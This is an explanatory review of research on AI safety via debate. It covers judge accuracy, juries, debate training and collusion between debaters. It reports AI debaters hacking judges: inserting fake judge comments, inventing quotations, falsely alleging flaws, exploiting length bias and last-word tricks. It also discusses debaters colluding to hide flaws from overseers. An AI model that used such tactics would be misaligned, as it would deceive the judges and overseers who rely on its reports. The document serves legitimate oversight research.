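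Results for AI judges were mixed. Most could already answer the questions without debate, so it had little to add. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers also instructed some judges to hold a true or a false belief about the subject. With Claude Sonnet 4, debate slightly raised the accuracy of judges given true beliefs, from 91.4% to 93.4%, and lowered the accuracy of those given false beliefs, from 13.1% to 8.1%.

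Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to give up a belief. That would explain why the hidden-story experiments gave such good results. The AI judges may also have just been following their instructions, which told them to answer from an assigned viewpoint but to revise it for sufficiently strong reasons.

### Judges who defer to the adviser

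In all these comparisons, the consultant defended a wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would score 50%. In ordinary use, an AI system is right more often than that, and people know it, so they can get good results by agreeing with it without judging its arguments.

Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions and guesses on the rest, scoring 70%. An AI system also gets 70% right. If the person answers the questions they know and accepts the AI system's answers to the others, they score 82%, better than either alone. This looks like successful supervision, even though the AI system could lie without being caught on any question the person doesn't know the answer to.

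Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, found signs of this strategy in data from a well-known 2022 experiment, in which people who talked with a language model outscored both the model alone and people working alone. On general-knowledge questions, people who ended up with the right answer had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up with the wrong one. The most accurate had sent none. If questioning the model had caused the improvement, longer conversations should have produced more right answers. The pattern did not appear on questions about long stories that people had no time to read, where hardly anyone could have known the answer beforehand.

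Recchia and colleagues then tested 192 people on questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time. People who talked to it before answering were right 69% of the time, and those who also read a short argument for each of the two answers were right 73% of the time. The difference between 73% and 75% could be chance, so the people who read the arguments did no better than they would have by copying the model's answers.

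More effort did not make people more accurate than GPT-4. In the main study, 106 people answered 48 questions each, researching every one online for about 20 minutes, or some 16 hours per person. They first saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, as in the earlier experiment. After their research, they were right 74% of the time. A second group, which also had a list of research suggestions from the model, was right 73% of the time.

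People became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research even when it was wrong, although they moved further towards it when it was right. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the model. Finding nothing is evidence for an answer only if the search would probably have turned up an error, and a beginner researching the law of evidence may miss one. Experts judged that only 39% of the model's suggestions for the questions it had answered wrongly were likely to lead a beginner towards the right answer.

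None of these people saw a full debate with rebuttals, so the results don't show that debate fails. The right comparison for debate is a model that simply gives judges its best answer, and the results show that this is hard to beat. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which any method of supervising a leading model had helped human judges do better.

### Style that moves verdicts

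Judges may respond to things that have nothing to do with who is right. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with four detective stories. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, before judges who had not read the story. In most versions, one of them used a rhetorical device:

- anchoring, which gives extra weight to whatever the judge heard first
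- extra length, including one more supporting reason
- logical fallacies, such as a false choice between two options
- jargon that sounds expert but adds nothing

The 369 participants each judged one debate and earned a bonus if they identified the culprit. On average, the devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. Estimates for individual devices ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for extra length, but each was based on too few people to rule out chance.

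Suppose judges are normally right 75% of the time. If only the dishonest debater used such a device, the judges' accuracy would fall to about 66%, and the likelihood ratio of a verdict would fall from 3 to about 2. If both debaters used one, the effects might cancel out, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

The researchers first showed each altered debate to six AI judges and rewrote it unless at least one judge moved towards the side using the device and none moved away. The 8.6-point estimate therefore applies to rhetoric chosen to be effective, and ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect. But a debater trained to win would select its rhetoric in much the same way, which is one way judge hacking could arise.

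Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the order never changed within a story. The true side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the first two may simply have been easier to solve. Running each story in both orders would tell these explanations apart.

The 88 judges who correctly identified which side was using a device chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Among judges who explained their verdict, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Telling judges to look for physical evidence might help, but people who do this unprompted may just be better at solving mysteries.

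### Allowing for a judge who is sometimes wrong

Asking more judges helps with mistakes they make independently, but not with systematic errors, which they all make on the same kind of question. A debater can win by steering the debate towards these errors.

One proposal would change the rules of debate so that it could tolerate rare systematic errors. It assumes that the judge is wrong about only a small share of questions, say 1%, and that nobody knows which. Alice argues for a claim and Bob argues against it. Bob chooses up to 1% of the questions a judge might be asked, and whenever the debate reaches one of these, he can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

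If Alice's false claim depends on questions that judges get wrong, Bob puts those questions in his set and supplies the right answers. A dishonest Bob can use the same power to overturn right answers. An honest Alice therefore needs an argument that would survive whichever 1% of questions he chose. If both have unlimited computing power, she can win exactly when she has such an argument. As in the protocols for obfuscated arguments, the rule protects the judge by giving up some true claims with only fragile support.

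Bob's set would be far too long to write down, so the organisers could instead copy Bob at the start of the debate and ask the copy whether each question that came up belonged to the set. They could test the copy on random questions to check that it picked no more than 1% of them. But the copy would have to identify from the start which questions would matter, and it may not be able to.

A harder problem is deciding what the 1% should be a percentage of. People might answer 99% of everyday questions correctly but usually misjudge how fast something grows when it keeps doubling. Skilled debaters could make most of their disputes end in a question about doubling. If the 1% refers to everyday questions, Bob can put every question about doubling in his set, and an honest Alice can't win if her argument depends on one of them. If it refers to the questions that debaters reach, the judge may be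 wrong about far more than 1% of them. Researchers can see which questions trained debaters reach, but they would still have to assume how often the judge gets them wrong.

One critic asked how experiments could check the assumed share when many of the questions have no answer key. A supporter of the proposal replied that larger teams of experts with more time could answer some questions more accurately, which would show roughly how often ordinary judges go wrong. Another option is to raise the share until debates stop producing useful results and then lower it slightly. The supporter admitted that this isn't ideal, because it finds the largest error rate the method can tolerate, and the judge's real error rate may be higher. The share would be even harder to check for moral questions, which have no agreed answer key.

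The critic also worried that Bob might have too much power even with a small share. Suppose the debate is about whether a drug damages the liver. The questions that bear on that drug are a tiny fraction of the questions in medicine, so Bob could put them all in his set and win whether or not Alice was right. The critic was unsure how far this objection applied in practice. It depends on Bob choosing his set after seeing the question, which the version with the copy allows.

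### Juries

Another remedy is to use several judges whose errors differ. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata argued in 2026 that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury might reduce the risk. Suppose three judges each fall for a fifth of a debater's tricks. The majority is always right if no trick fools more than one judge, but the jury is no better than a single judge if all three fall for the same tricks. A debater who knows the jury will look for tricks that fool two members at once, so the jury's reliability is limited by the questions where its members' errors overlap most.

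Carro and colleagues tested juries by combining the verdicts of people who had read a debate. Majority votes were right 62.5% of the time. Giving more weight to confident jurors raised this to 65.3%, the highest accuracy in any of their tests with human judges. They report this as an improvement from 45.8%, but most of the gain came from reading the debate. Single judges in much the same data were right 61.3% of the time after reading it, so combining verdicts added about four points at most. With independent judges of that accuracy, a majority vote would be right 67% of the time with three judges and 73% with seven.

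Discussing the debate did not clearly improve people's accuracy. In one condition, groups of two to four people discussed it with a neutral coordinator for up to ten minutes, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. In another, each person discussed it with two AI models that defended opposite answers, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be due to chance.

Discussion can make panels of AI judges less accurate. Researchers instructed some members of each panel to start with a true belief and the others with a false one. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a member who disagreed with the other two gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time, but a wrong answer only 17.7% of the time. Making the panel agree on a verdict reduced its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

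Mixed panels, whose members could be different models, did better. In mixed panels of three, members in a wrong minority gave way to the majority 25.8% of the time, compared with 18.7% for those in a right minority. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3% but did not help panels of seven copies. The members of the mixed panels also had different personas, so either the models or the personas could explain the improvement. Enlarging a panel from three to seven made no significant difference under any arrangement.

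These debaters defended fixed statements and did not try to find weaknesses the jurors shared. Voudouris and colleagues consider a search for such weaknesses the crucial test, because a jury can do well on average and still fail on the claims a dishonest debater would choose.

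## Whether stronger or trained debaters make verdicts more accurate

Training debaters against a judge might make them better at finding flaws in each other's arguments, which would make verdicts more accurate. But it also gives them a reason to look for the judge's weaknesses, and it might teach them judge hacking, which means winning verdicts by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. As debaters become more capable than the judge, accuracy will rise or fall depending on which skill improves faster.

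### AI models as judges

Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which a weaker AI model judges stronger ones, because people can't supply enough verdicts. Carro and colleagues collected 507 verdicts from people and more than 75,000 from models.

Companies may also end up using AI judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect current AI systems to supply the rewards for training the next generation, while people design the rules of debate and audit the results. If so, an experiment with an AI judge tests the method roughly as companies would apply it.

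Results from AI judges are only a limited guide to how people would judge. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate made people more accurate but didn't help Claude Sonnet 4, which could already answer most of the questions. An AI judge may also share blind spots with debaters trained on similar data, or have weaknesses from its own training. Before Arnesen and colleagues retrained it, for example, GPT-4 Turbo sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. People might also grow suspicious of a trick after seeing it many times, but researchers usually keep an AI judge fixed while they train the debaters, so it can't learn to do the same.

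These experiments can therefore show that certain rules let debaters exploit a fixed judge, or that an opponent slows the exploitation, but not how often a human judge would be right.

### Better debaters and the same judge

In Khan and colleagues' early hidden-story experiments, judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on all of them, and stronger debaters made judges more accurate, though by less than in earlier work.

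When the judge could not see the relevant text, debate made verdicts more accurate than letting the judge answer directly, but less accurate than showing the judge the text. On tasks without a hidden text, debate gave judges who were somewhat weaker than the debaters little or no advantage over answering directly.

None of those debaters had trained for debate. Arnesen and colleagues were the first to show that such training could make a judge more accurate. Their debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small model, arguing about stories the judge had not read. For each speech, the researchers estimated how confident the judge would end up in the speaker's side, and they trained the model to prefer speeches that raised this confidence, without using an answer key. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training consultants to persuade the judge brought no such improvement.

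Arnesen and colleagues also tried double consultancy, in which the judge hears a separate case for each side. This closed most of the gap between consultancy and debate, so most of debate's advantage came from letting the judge hear both sides. However, the judge's accuracy rose with the advocates' skill only in debate. That suggests rebuttal becomes more valuable as advocates improve. The comparison is uneven, though, because the consultants had trained to persuade a judge who hears only one side rather than to beat a rival.

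The judge in this experiment was GPT-4 Turbo, a much larger model than the debaters. The debaters' main advantage was that they had read the story. We can therefore learn little from the result about debaters that reason better than their judge.

According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared debate with three other games in which weaker systems oversee stronger ones. They measured the difference in ability in Elo points, the units used for chess ratings. A player rated 400 points higher should score about ten times as much as the opponent. For a given difference, debate had the highest success rate of the four games, but the rate fell in every game as the overseen system became stronger.

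Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap in ability between judge and debaters is moderate. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, debate sometimes made judges less accurate when they were much weaker than the debaters or were the same model. Carro and colleagues' AI judges roughly fit this pattern, since all three small open models did worse after reading debates, though only one drop was statistically significant. Their human judges fit it less well, because they were presumably furthest behind the debaters and still gained.

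### A critic that knows more than the judge

A stronger debater is useful only if the judge benefits from some of its ability. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests when this happens, using problems that the judge can see in full, drawn from competitive programming and from ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid-pattern puzzles. One model, the proposer, solves the problem and defends its answer. Another copy of that model, the critic, decides whether it agrees and explains why. A weaker model from the same family then judges whether the answer is right. The paper compares this debate with a consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own answer.

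Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of models. An update by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), *When does debate help a weak judge*, added mathematics, and debate then won in five of eight. The table gives the judge's macro-F1, which averages its performance on right answers and on wrong ones. If 61% of answers were right, a judge that accepted every answer would have an accuracy of 61% but a macro-F1 of 38.

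| Task | Proposer and judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 90.6 |
| Grid puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 77.3 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 79.1 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 73.9 |
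| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 69.0 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 74.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 57.5 |

The mathematics results are less impressive than the count of five suggests. The gpt-oss judge did better with debate than with consultancy, but only because consultancy made its verdicts worse. It did just as well when it saw only the answer as it did with debate.

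Where debate helped, it mostly helped judges reject wrong answers. For the larger Qwen pair on programming problems, the published figures imply that the judge accepted about 95% of right answers in both formats. It accepted about 62% of wrong answers after consultancy but only 33% after debate, so the likelihood ratio of an acceptance was about 1.5 after consultancy and 2.9 after debate. A simpler prompt roughly halved debate's gain in macro-F1 over consultancy for this pair, mainly because the judge did better with consultancy under that prompt.

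In the original five pairings, debate helped only when two conditions held:

- The critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.
- The judge checked the criticism instead of taking it as testimony.

The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge at classifying answers, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better than its judge. To see whether judges checked anything, the researchers reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts for signs that the judge had done its own working. In the three successful pairings, judges had done so in at least 91% of the debates reviewed. The gpt-oss judge did its own working in 82% of the consultancies reviewed but only 31% of the debates, and the smaller Qwen judge did so in 67% of consultancies and 53% of debates. Each of the five pairings met both conditions or neither, so they can't show which condition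 matters more.

Even the successful judges may have relied heavily on the critic. When the critic was wrong, the larger Qwen judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it classifies correctly, fell from 0.88 to 0.47. Critics are more often wrong about hard problems, which would explain some of the drop. But Elasky and colleagues think the judge was probably accepting the critic's view without checking it.

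A judge can do well by copying a better-informed critic if the critic is trying to be right. Another debate researcher objected that this set-up was a grader with extra help, not adversarial debate, and Elasky and colleagues agreed that their critics were not adversaries. A critic rewarded whenever the judge rejected an answer could exploit a judge who copied it.

Rebuttals added nothing measurable. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the answer and the critic's opening statement agreed with judges who read the full debate on 94% to 99% of verdicts. The models had not been trained to debate, so rebuttals could still be useful in training.

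### Training with and without a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) describe Google DeepMind's training experiment in a paper with the same title as Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post. Its subject is reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing what the reward is meant to encourage. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where an AI judge supplies the reward. Each debate runs as follows:

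1. Alice solves a competition mathematics problem and explains her answer.
2. Bob reads her solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the remainder.

One model, roughly comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both roles and learns from both. The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that never changes. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems by itself. Alice started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers used an answer key only to measure the results, except in one comparison run where it supplied the rewards.

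Without Bob, Alice's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while her reward kept rising. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. The run with the answer key reached 77.3%, so adding Bob as a critic closed about 45% of the gap. The gain of two percentage points is modest, but staying near the peak is useful because, without an answer key, nobody could tell when Alice's accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

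The transcripts show that when Alice had no critic, she began to hack the judge by adding fake comments from the judge or Bob to her solutions. About 90% of her solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice did not start hacking the judge this way when Bob was there to criticise her.

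To keep training stable with two players, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained Alice. Slower learning might itself delay hacking, so Bob may have contributed less to the delay than the results suggest.

Competition without criticism did not help. In another test, the judge compared two of Alice's solutions and rewarded the better one, much as in double consultancy. Alice learned to hack this judge faster than one that assessed a single solution.

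Hacking also seems to spread easily between problems. When the researchers trained Alice on a fifth of the problems, what she learned about pleasing the judge carried over to new problems better than what she learned from the answer key, which carried over poorly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge may make similar errors on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific.

### Critics that hack the judge

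Bob can exploit the judge too. In preliminary runs without a word limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost all problems, because the judge favoured length. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that Alice's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they may also stop Bob from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless designers restrict the players.

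The word limit didn't make Bob honest. His instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but conceding lowered his reward, and late in training he rarely did it. He pointed out steps Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled over wording and declared in capital letters that her solution had a catastrophic flaw. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare him to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. They accept his dishonesty because they would use only Alice's first answer after training, so his lies matter only if they make her answers worse.

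Another team, working at about the same time, saw critics hack a judge more thoroughly. Copies of Qwen3-30B debated competition mathematics before a much smaller judge, Llama 3.1 8B. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. When it had two turns, it first said that the solution looked correct, then attacked it in its last statement, which the proposer could not answer. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. Yet the proposer's accuracy kept rising, and it finished more accurate than a model trained without a critic but less accurate than one trained with an answer key. These results come from one training run per setup.

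A proposer's answers can get better while the judge's verdicts get worse. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones. A right answer is still five times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one, so training can improve the proposer. But the judge rejects 90% of right answers and 98% of wrong ones, so a rejection has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1 in favour of the answer being wrong. Someone reading one of these debates would learn almost nothing from seeing the answer rejected.

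Kenton and colleagues point out that the other team used easier problems, which its model could mostly solve from the start, and then restricted the model's reasoning to make them harder. Critique length may also have mattered, since the other team's critic could write up to 768 tokens (several hundred words) per turn, while Bob was limited to 50 to 150 words.

Kenton and colleagues also tested a weaker judge, by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Bob then routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claimed that she had misread the problem. Letting Alice reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable, and her accuracy was close to what she achieved with the stronger judge. Her reply had made no difference with the stronger judge. So a rebuttal can help in training when the judge is too weak to detect false claims like Bob's,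 even though rebuttals added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' experiments.

Bob's honest criticism may be limited more by what the judge will accept than by what he knows. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded him for classifying Alice's answers correctly, using the answer key, and he learned to do it fairly well. When they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. They suspect the judge was too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to persuade.

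### Whether the critic has to train as well

Supporters of debate hope that both sides will improve together. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment tested whether the critic's improvement matters, using selection in place of training because it takes less compute. The researchers generated 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution. They then favoured the solutions that a weak judge scored highest and, in some tests, the critiques that lowered those scores most.

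On programming problems without a critic, choosing solutions that the judge liked made the chosen solutions less accurate. Adding a critic largely prevented this. But choosing more damaging critiques made no measurable difference to accuracy on programming problems, formal proofs or grid puzzles, compared with using a critic that simply followed instructions.

By contrast, in Google DeepMind's preliminary runs, training Alice against fixed critics worked no better than training her without one. This suggested to Kenton and colleagues that Bob had to learn alongside her. The results may differ because selecting from 50 solutions puts much less pressure on a fixed critic than a long training run, in which Alice can discover tricks that she would almost never have tried at first. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that a stronger critic might start to help only once the proposer has learned to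 get past the fixed one. The main tests covered just 28 problems, so they could have missed a small benefit.

### When checking a few facts misleads the judge

In one small experiment, letting the judge check some of the debaters' claims made verdicts worse. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated questions about invented countries, using a description that the judge could not see. The judge could ask another model whether the description supported particular claims.

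| Questions the judge could ask | Wrong verdicts, 70B judge | Wrong verdicts, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

With two questions, the likelihood ratio of the larger judge's verdict fell from about 52 to about 10, assuming the judge was equally accurate whichever answer was right. With 20 questions, the judge made no errors, but that test included only 39 debates.

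Some of the new errors came from the checker, the model that answered the judge's questions. In one debate, the judge asked whether the description stated that a government had paid a penalty without dispute. The description mentioned the payment but not whether anyone had disputed it. The checker answered "no" instead of "not addressed", which made the honest debater look unreliable. In other debates, the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then trusted that debater more.

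The conference organiser in Zhang and colleagues' example could rely on a random check because the schedule had to meet every item on the list. Here the judge picked the claims, and a claim could pass or fail without settling the question. A better checker would fix some of these errors, but the judge would still have to know which facts mattered.

### What answer keys leave untested

Researchers use mathematics and programming because they can score the answers. Tasks such as designing an experiment or summarising a long set of documents have no answer key. In these tasks, a persuasive but unsound argument may be harder to detect, and a judge usually can't work out the answer alone.

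The experiments also score only the final answer, so a model that reaches the right number through bad reasoning counts as correct, although a user might want to rely on the reasoning too. In Google DeepMind's version, this scoring may make the judge's job harder. If Bob shows that one of Alice's steps is wrong, the judge still has to decide whether her final answer is right, and may have to solve the problem to find out. Debate was supposed to spare the judge that work by narrowing the dispute to one small claim.

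Researchers also rely on the answer key to tell when a protocol is failing. Anyone would notice a critic that wins nearly every debate, but Kenton and colleagues needed the key to see that Alice's accuracy was falling as her reward rose. Without a key, designers might choose a word limit that produces balanced, sensible-looking debates but still rewards wrong answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful AI judge for tasks that have no key. That would reveal some errors, but not those that both judges make.

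### The debate safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues sketched one in which debate training helps make an AI system honest. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, their argument requires debate to supply a reward that developers can trust, and it depends on assumptions about convergence, exploration and obfuscated arguments.

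The training experiments provide the most direct evidence about the reward. In Google DeepMind's experiments, a critic kept an AI judge's verdicts informative for much longer, but only after the designers found a suitable word limit. The other team's judge became less reliable as training went on. Before using debate, developers could test whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge and whether the judge checks what the critic says. The first test needs an answer key.

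Convergence means that training brings the debaters close to the best possible play, which is what the theoretical guarantees describe. Kenton and colleagues matched Alice and Bob against earlier and later versions of each other. Both seemed to stop improving by about 40% of the way through training, with no sign of cycling between strategies. But debaters can stop improving without playing well. Alice levelled off below the accuracy she could reach with an answer key, and a later test showed that Bob was better at recognising errors than at persuading the judge of them.

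Exploration means the model tries enough different strategies that training can find and reward the good ones. Kenton and colleagues made this harder by instructing Alice to give wrong answers. Alice soon began ignoring the instruction, because right answers received more reward, and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. They call this a relatively mild test. If a model had learned to mislead and deliberately avoided honest strategies during training, the judge might have nothing better to reward. One of the people behind the safety case has described possible ways to guarantee enough exploration, but does not yet know whether any of them will work.

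The assumption about obfuscated arguments remains largely untested. Bob usually had at most 150 words to criticise a solution to a single mathematics problem, and neither player broke a long argument into sub-claims. A direct test would need questions that the debaters can answer only with long arguments, and an answer key to show when both debaters had missed a flaw.

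## Collusion, shared errors and selective use of true claims

Two debaters may both pass over a flaw because neither can see it, or because neither wants to mention it. Suppose Alice says that a bridge is safe, although an inspection photograph shows a crack. Debate relies on Bob to point out the crack and to have no other agenda. That can go wrong in three ways:

- Collusion: Bob sees the crack but keeps quiet, because he and Alice both gain if the judge doesn't know about it.
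- Shared error: Bob wants to win and would mention the crack, but he misses it just as Alice did.
- Selective use of true claims: Bob points out the crack and the judge rightly decides that the bridge is unsafe. But a debater has chosen its evidence so that the judge also comes to blame a particular contractor.

These problems need different remedies. A larger reward for winning might stop Bob from colluding, but it won't help him see a crack he has missed.

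### Why a pure contest leaves nothing to share

Irving and colleagues defined debate as a zero-sum game, so the two debaters' chances of winning always add up to 100%. Suppose Bob has an objection that would raise his chance of beating Alice from 30% to 70%. If he withheld it, Alice's chance would be 40 points higher and his would be 40 points lower, so she couldn't fully compensate him for his silence and still benefit from it. Kovařík and Carey warn that without this zero-sum structure, debaters have an incentive to collaborate, possibly at the expense of accuracy.

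The post *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* argues that rule changes that look helpful can remove this protection. For example, organisers might penalise both sides for an inconclusive debate to discourage such outcomes. Suppose a win is worth 1 point and a loss 0, and Bob has noticed a subtle flaw in Alice's argument. If he raises it, he has a 40% chance of winning and a 60% chance of confusing the judge, which makes the debate inconclusive. If he makes a simpler and weaker point instead, he has a 20% chance of winning and otherwise loses.

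| Result of an inconclusive debate | Bob's average if he raises the flaw | Bob's average if he doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Half a point each | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Both lose a point | −0.2 | 0.2 |

With the penalty, Bob and Alice both do better if Bob hides the flaw, so they don't need an agreement.

### What can make collusion pay

Organisers control the rewards, but a trained model may also have goals other than winning the debate. Suppose two debaters both want AI systems to have more computing power, and a company asks them whether to build a data centre that both know will lose money. The debater arguing against it could win by showing the losses, but might care more about getting the data centre built.

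Even rivals usually share some interests. Suppose each debater wants the company to use it instead of the other. Each has an even chance of being chosen if the company keeps one of them, but both get nothing if the company abandons debate. Both therefore gain by hiding evidence that would lead the company to abandon debate.

Debaters with exactly opposite goals can still cooperate if they disagree about who is likely to win. They might agree to skip a difficult topic because each expects to win without it. Copies of one model are less likely to do this because they should make similar predictions.

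If debaters care only about the verdicts, they can't increase their total wins by colluding over repeated debates, because 100 debates always produce 100 wins. But two equally skilled debaters will win about 50 each whether or not they expose each other's errors, so if they share some other goal, they can collude to pursue it without winning fewer debates. Either could win more than 50 by breaking the agreement, but the other could retaliate in later debates.

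Training should undermine agreements to withhold objections, because a debater that breaks such an agreement will win more often, and training will reinforce that. But if debaters never try the objections, training has nothing to reinforce. Debaters that withhold winning objections have not reached the convergence that UK AISI's safety case assumes. Colluding may also be difficult. Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that debaters told to collude on one topic agreed less often on that topic than on others.

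Copies of one model may be able to collude without communicating. Suppose Alice and Bob are copies debating each other, and both would benefit from keeping a secret. If Bob treats Alice's choice as fixed, he will reveal the secret whenever that helps him win. But if he expects Alice to choose as he does, he only considers the cases where both reveal it or both keep it. He wins half the debates either way, so he keeps the secret.

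### Drexler's argument that collusion is fragile

Some people expect highly capable AI systems to collude against humans whenever humans use them to check one another. The engineer Eric Drexler disputes this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), arguing that collusion depends on conditions that designers can control. He later adapted the argument in the essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. The table lists the conditions for collusion, and the last column covers a debate between two copies of one model.

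| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | Two copies in a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants | Easier: there are only two |
| Collusion works even if some refuse | One defector ruins it | Harder: either can expose the other |
| Similar histories and goals | Diverse systems, opposed goals | Mixed: opposed rewards, but otherwise identical |
| Free communication | Restricted communication | Easier: each reads what the other writes |
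| Repeated, visible decisions | Single decisions, little visibility | Easier, if the debate has several rounds |
| Everyone knows the circumstances | Participants lack shared knowledge | Probably easier: both know the rules |

Drexler would have many different systems propose answers and many others criticise them, so that a single honest critic could expose a deception. He would also restrict what the systems can tell one another, and use fixed models that don't remember earlier questions, so they couldn't later punish a system that refused to collude. He thinks developers would want most of these features anyway, because they improve answers.

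His argument therefore supports a large and varied panel more than debate between two copies. One participant in a discussion of the argument accepted that careful design and many systems could make collusion very unlikely, but thought that two unconstrained debaters would become almost certain to collude as they approached superintelligence.

Another critic doubted that even 20 systems would be safe. If they are much smarter than their designers and would all gain by cooperating, they may find a way to do so that the designers did not foresee. They might predict one another's choices by modelling how the others think, without exchanging messages. A defender replied that the systems' intelligence alone does not show that every possible design would fail, and that Drexler claims only that some would work. That is a fair reply to someone who says collusion is inevitable, but a judge relying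 on a verdict still needs to know that the design in use is one that works.

The same critic thought that giving two AI systems exactly opposite goals would take far more control over their goals than designers have. Someone objected that reversing a mathematical objective is easy. Designers can give debaters opposite rewards, but they can't be sure that this will produce opposite goals.

The defender suggested counting copies as one source of information for some purposes. Auditors could also save a debater's state and rerun it many times with different inputs, which would make some deceptions risky. Debate could use this method with few extra resources, since it needs no second model.

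### Advisers who lean the same way

Advisers who want the same thing can fail to correct each other even without colluding. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) studied perfectly informed experts whose interests differ from those of the person they advise. In their model, a lone expert withholds substantial information, and whether adding a second expert helps depends on the second expert's interests.

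Suppose a town is building a flood wall, and only its engineers know how high the river can rise. They all want a wall that suits the river, but one always wants it a metre higher than the town would. In *A Model of Expertise*, consulting a second expert who leans the same way, such as another engineer who wants a higher wall, never helps, but consulting one who leans the other way always does. The town still won't learn everything the two engineers know if they simply advise it in turn, but it can if they hold a longer debate with rebuttals.

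In the theory of cheap talk, experts with exactly opposite interests are useless to a listener who can't check anything. The opposed engineers are still useful because, although they disagree by a metre or two, they agree that a higher river calls for a higher wall. Debaters who care only about winning have no such common interest with the judge, so the judge needs something to check. Two copies of a model may also want opposite verdicts while both favour building data centres. On that subject, the second copy is like a second engineer who also wants a higher wall.

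The later model in *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise* is an exception. A second expert can help even if that expert is as biased as the first or more so, and the decision maker prefers experts with equal biases to experts with opposite ones. The decision maker can gain by committing in advance to an "element of surprise". Two advisers with the same bias may therefore be useful if the person they advise can set the right rules and keep to them.

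### How often models make the same mistakes

A reward for winning cannot make a debater point out an error it hasn't detected. A rival from another company is more likely to catch such an error if the two companies' models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the smaller leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the larger one, the figures were 42% and 13%.

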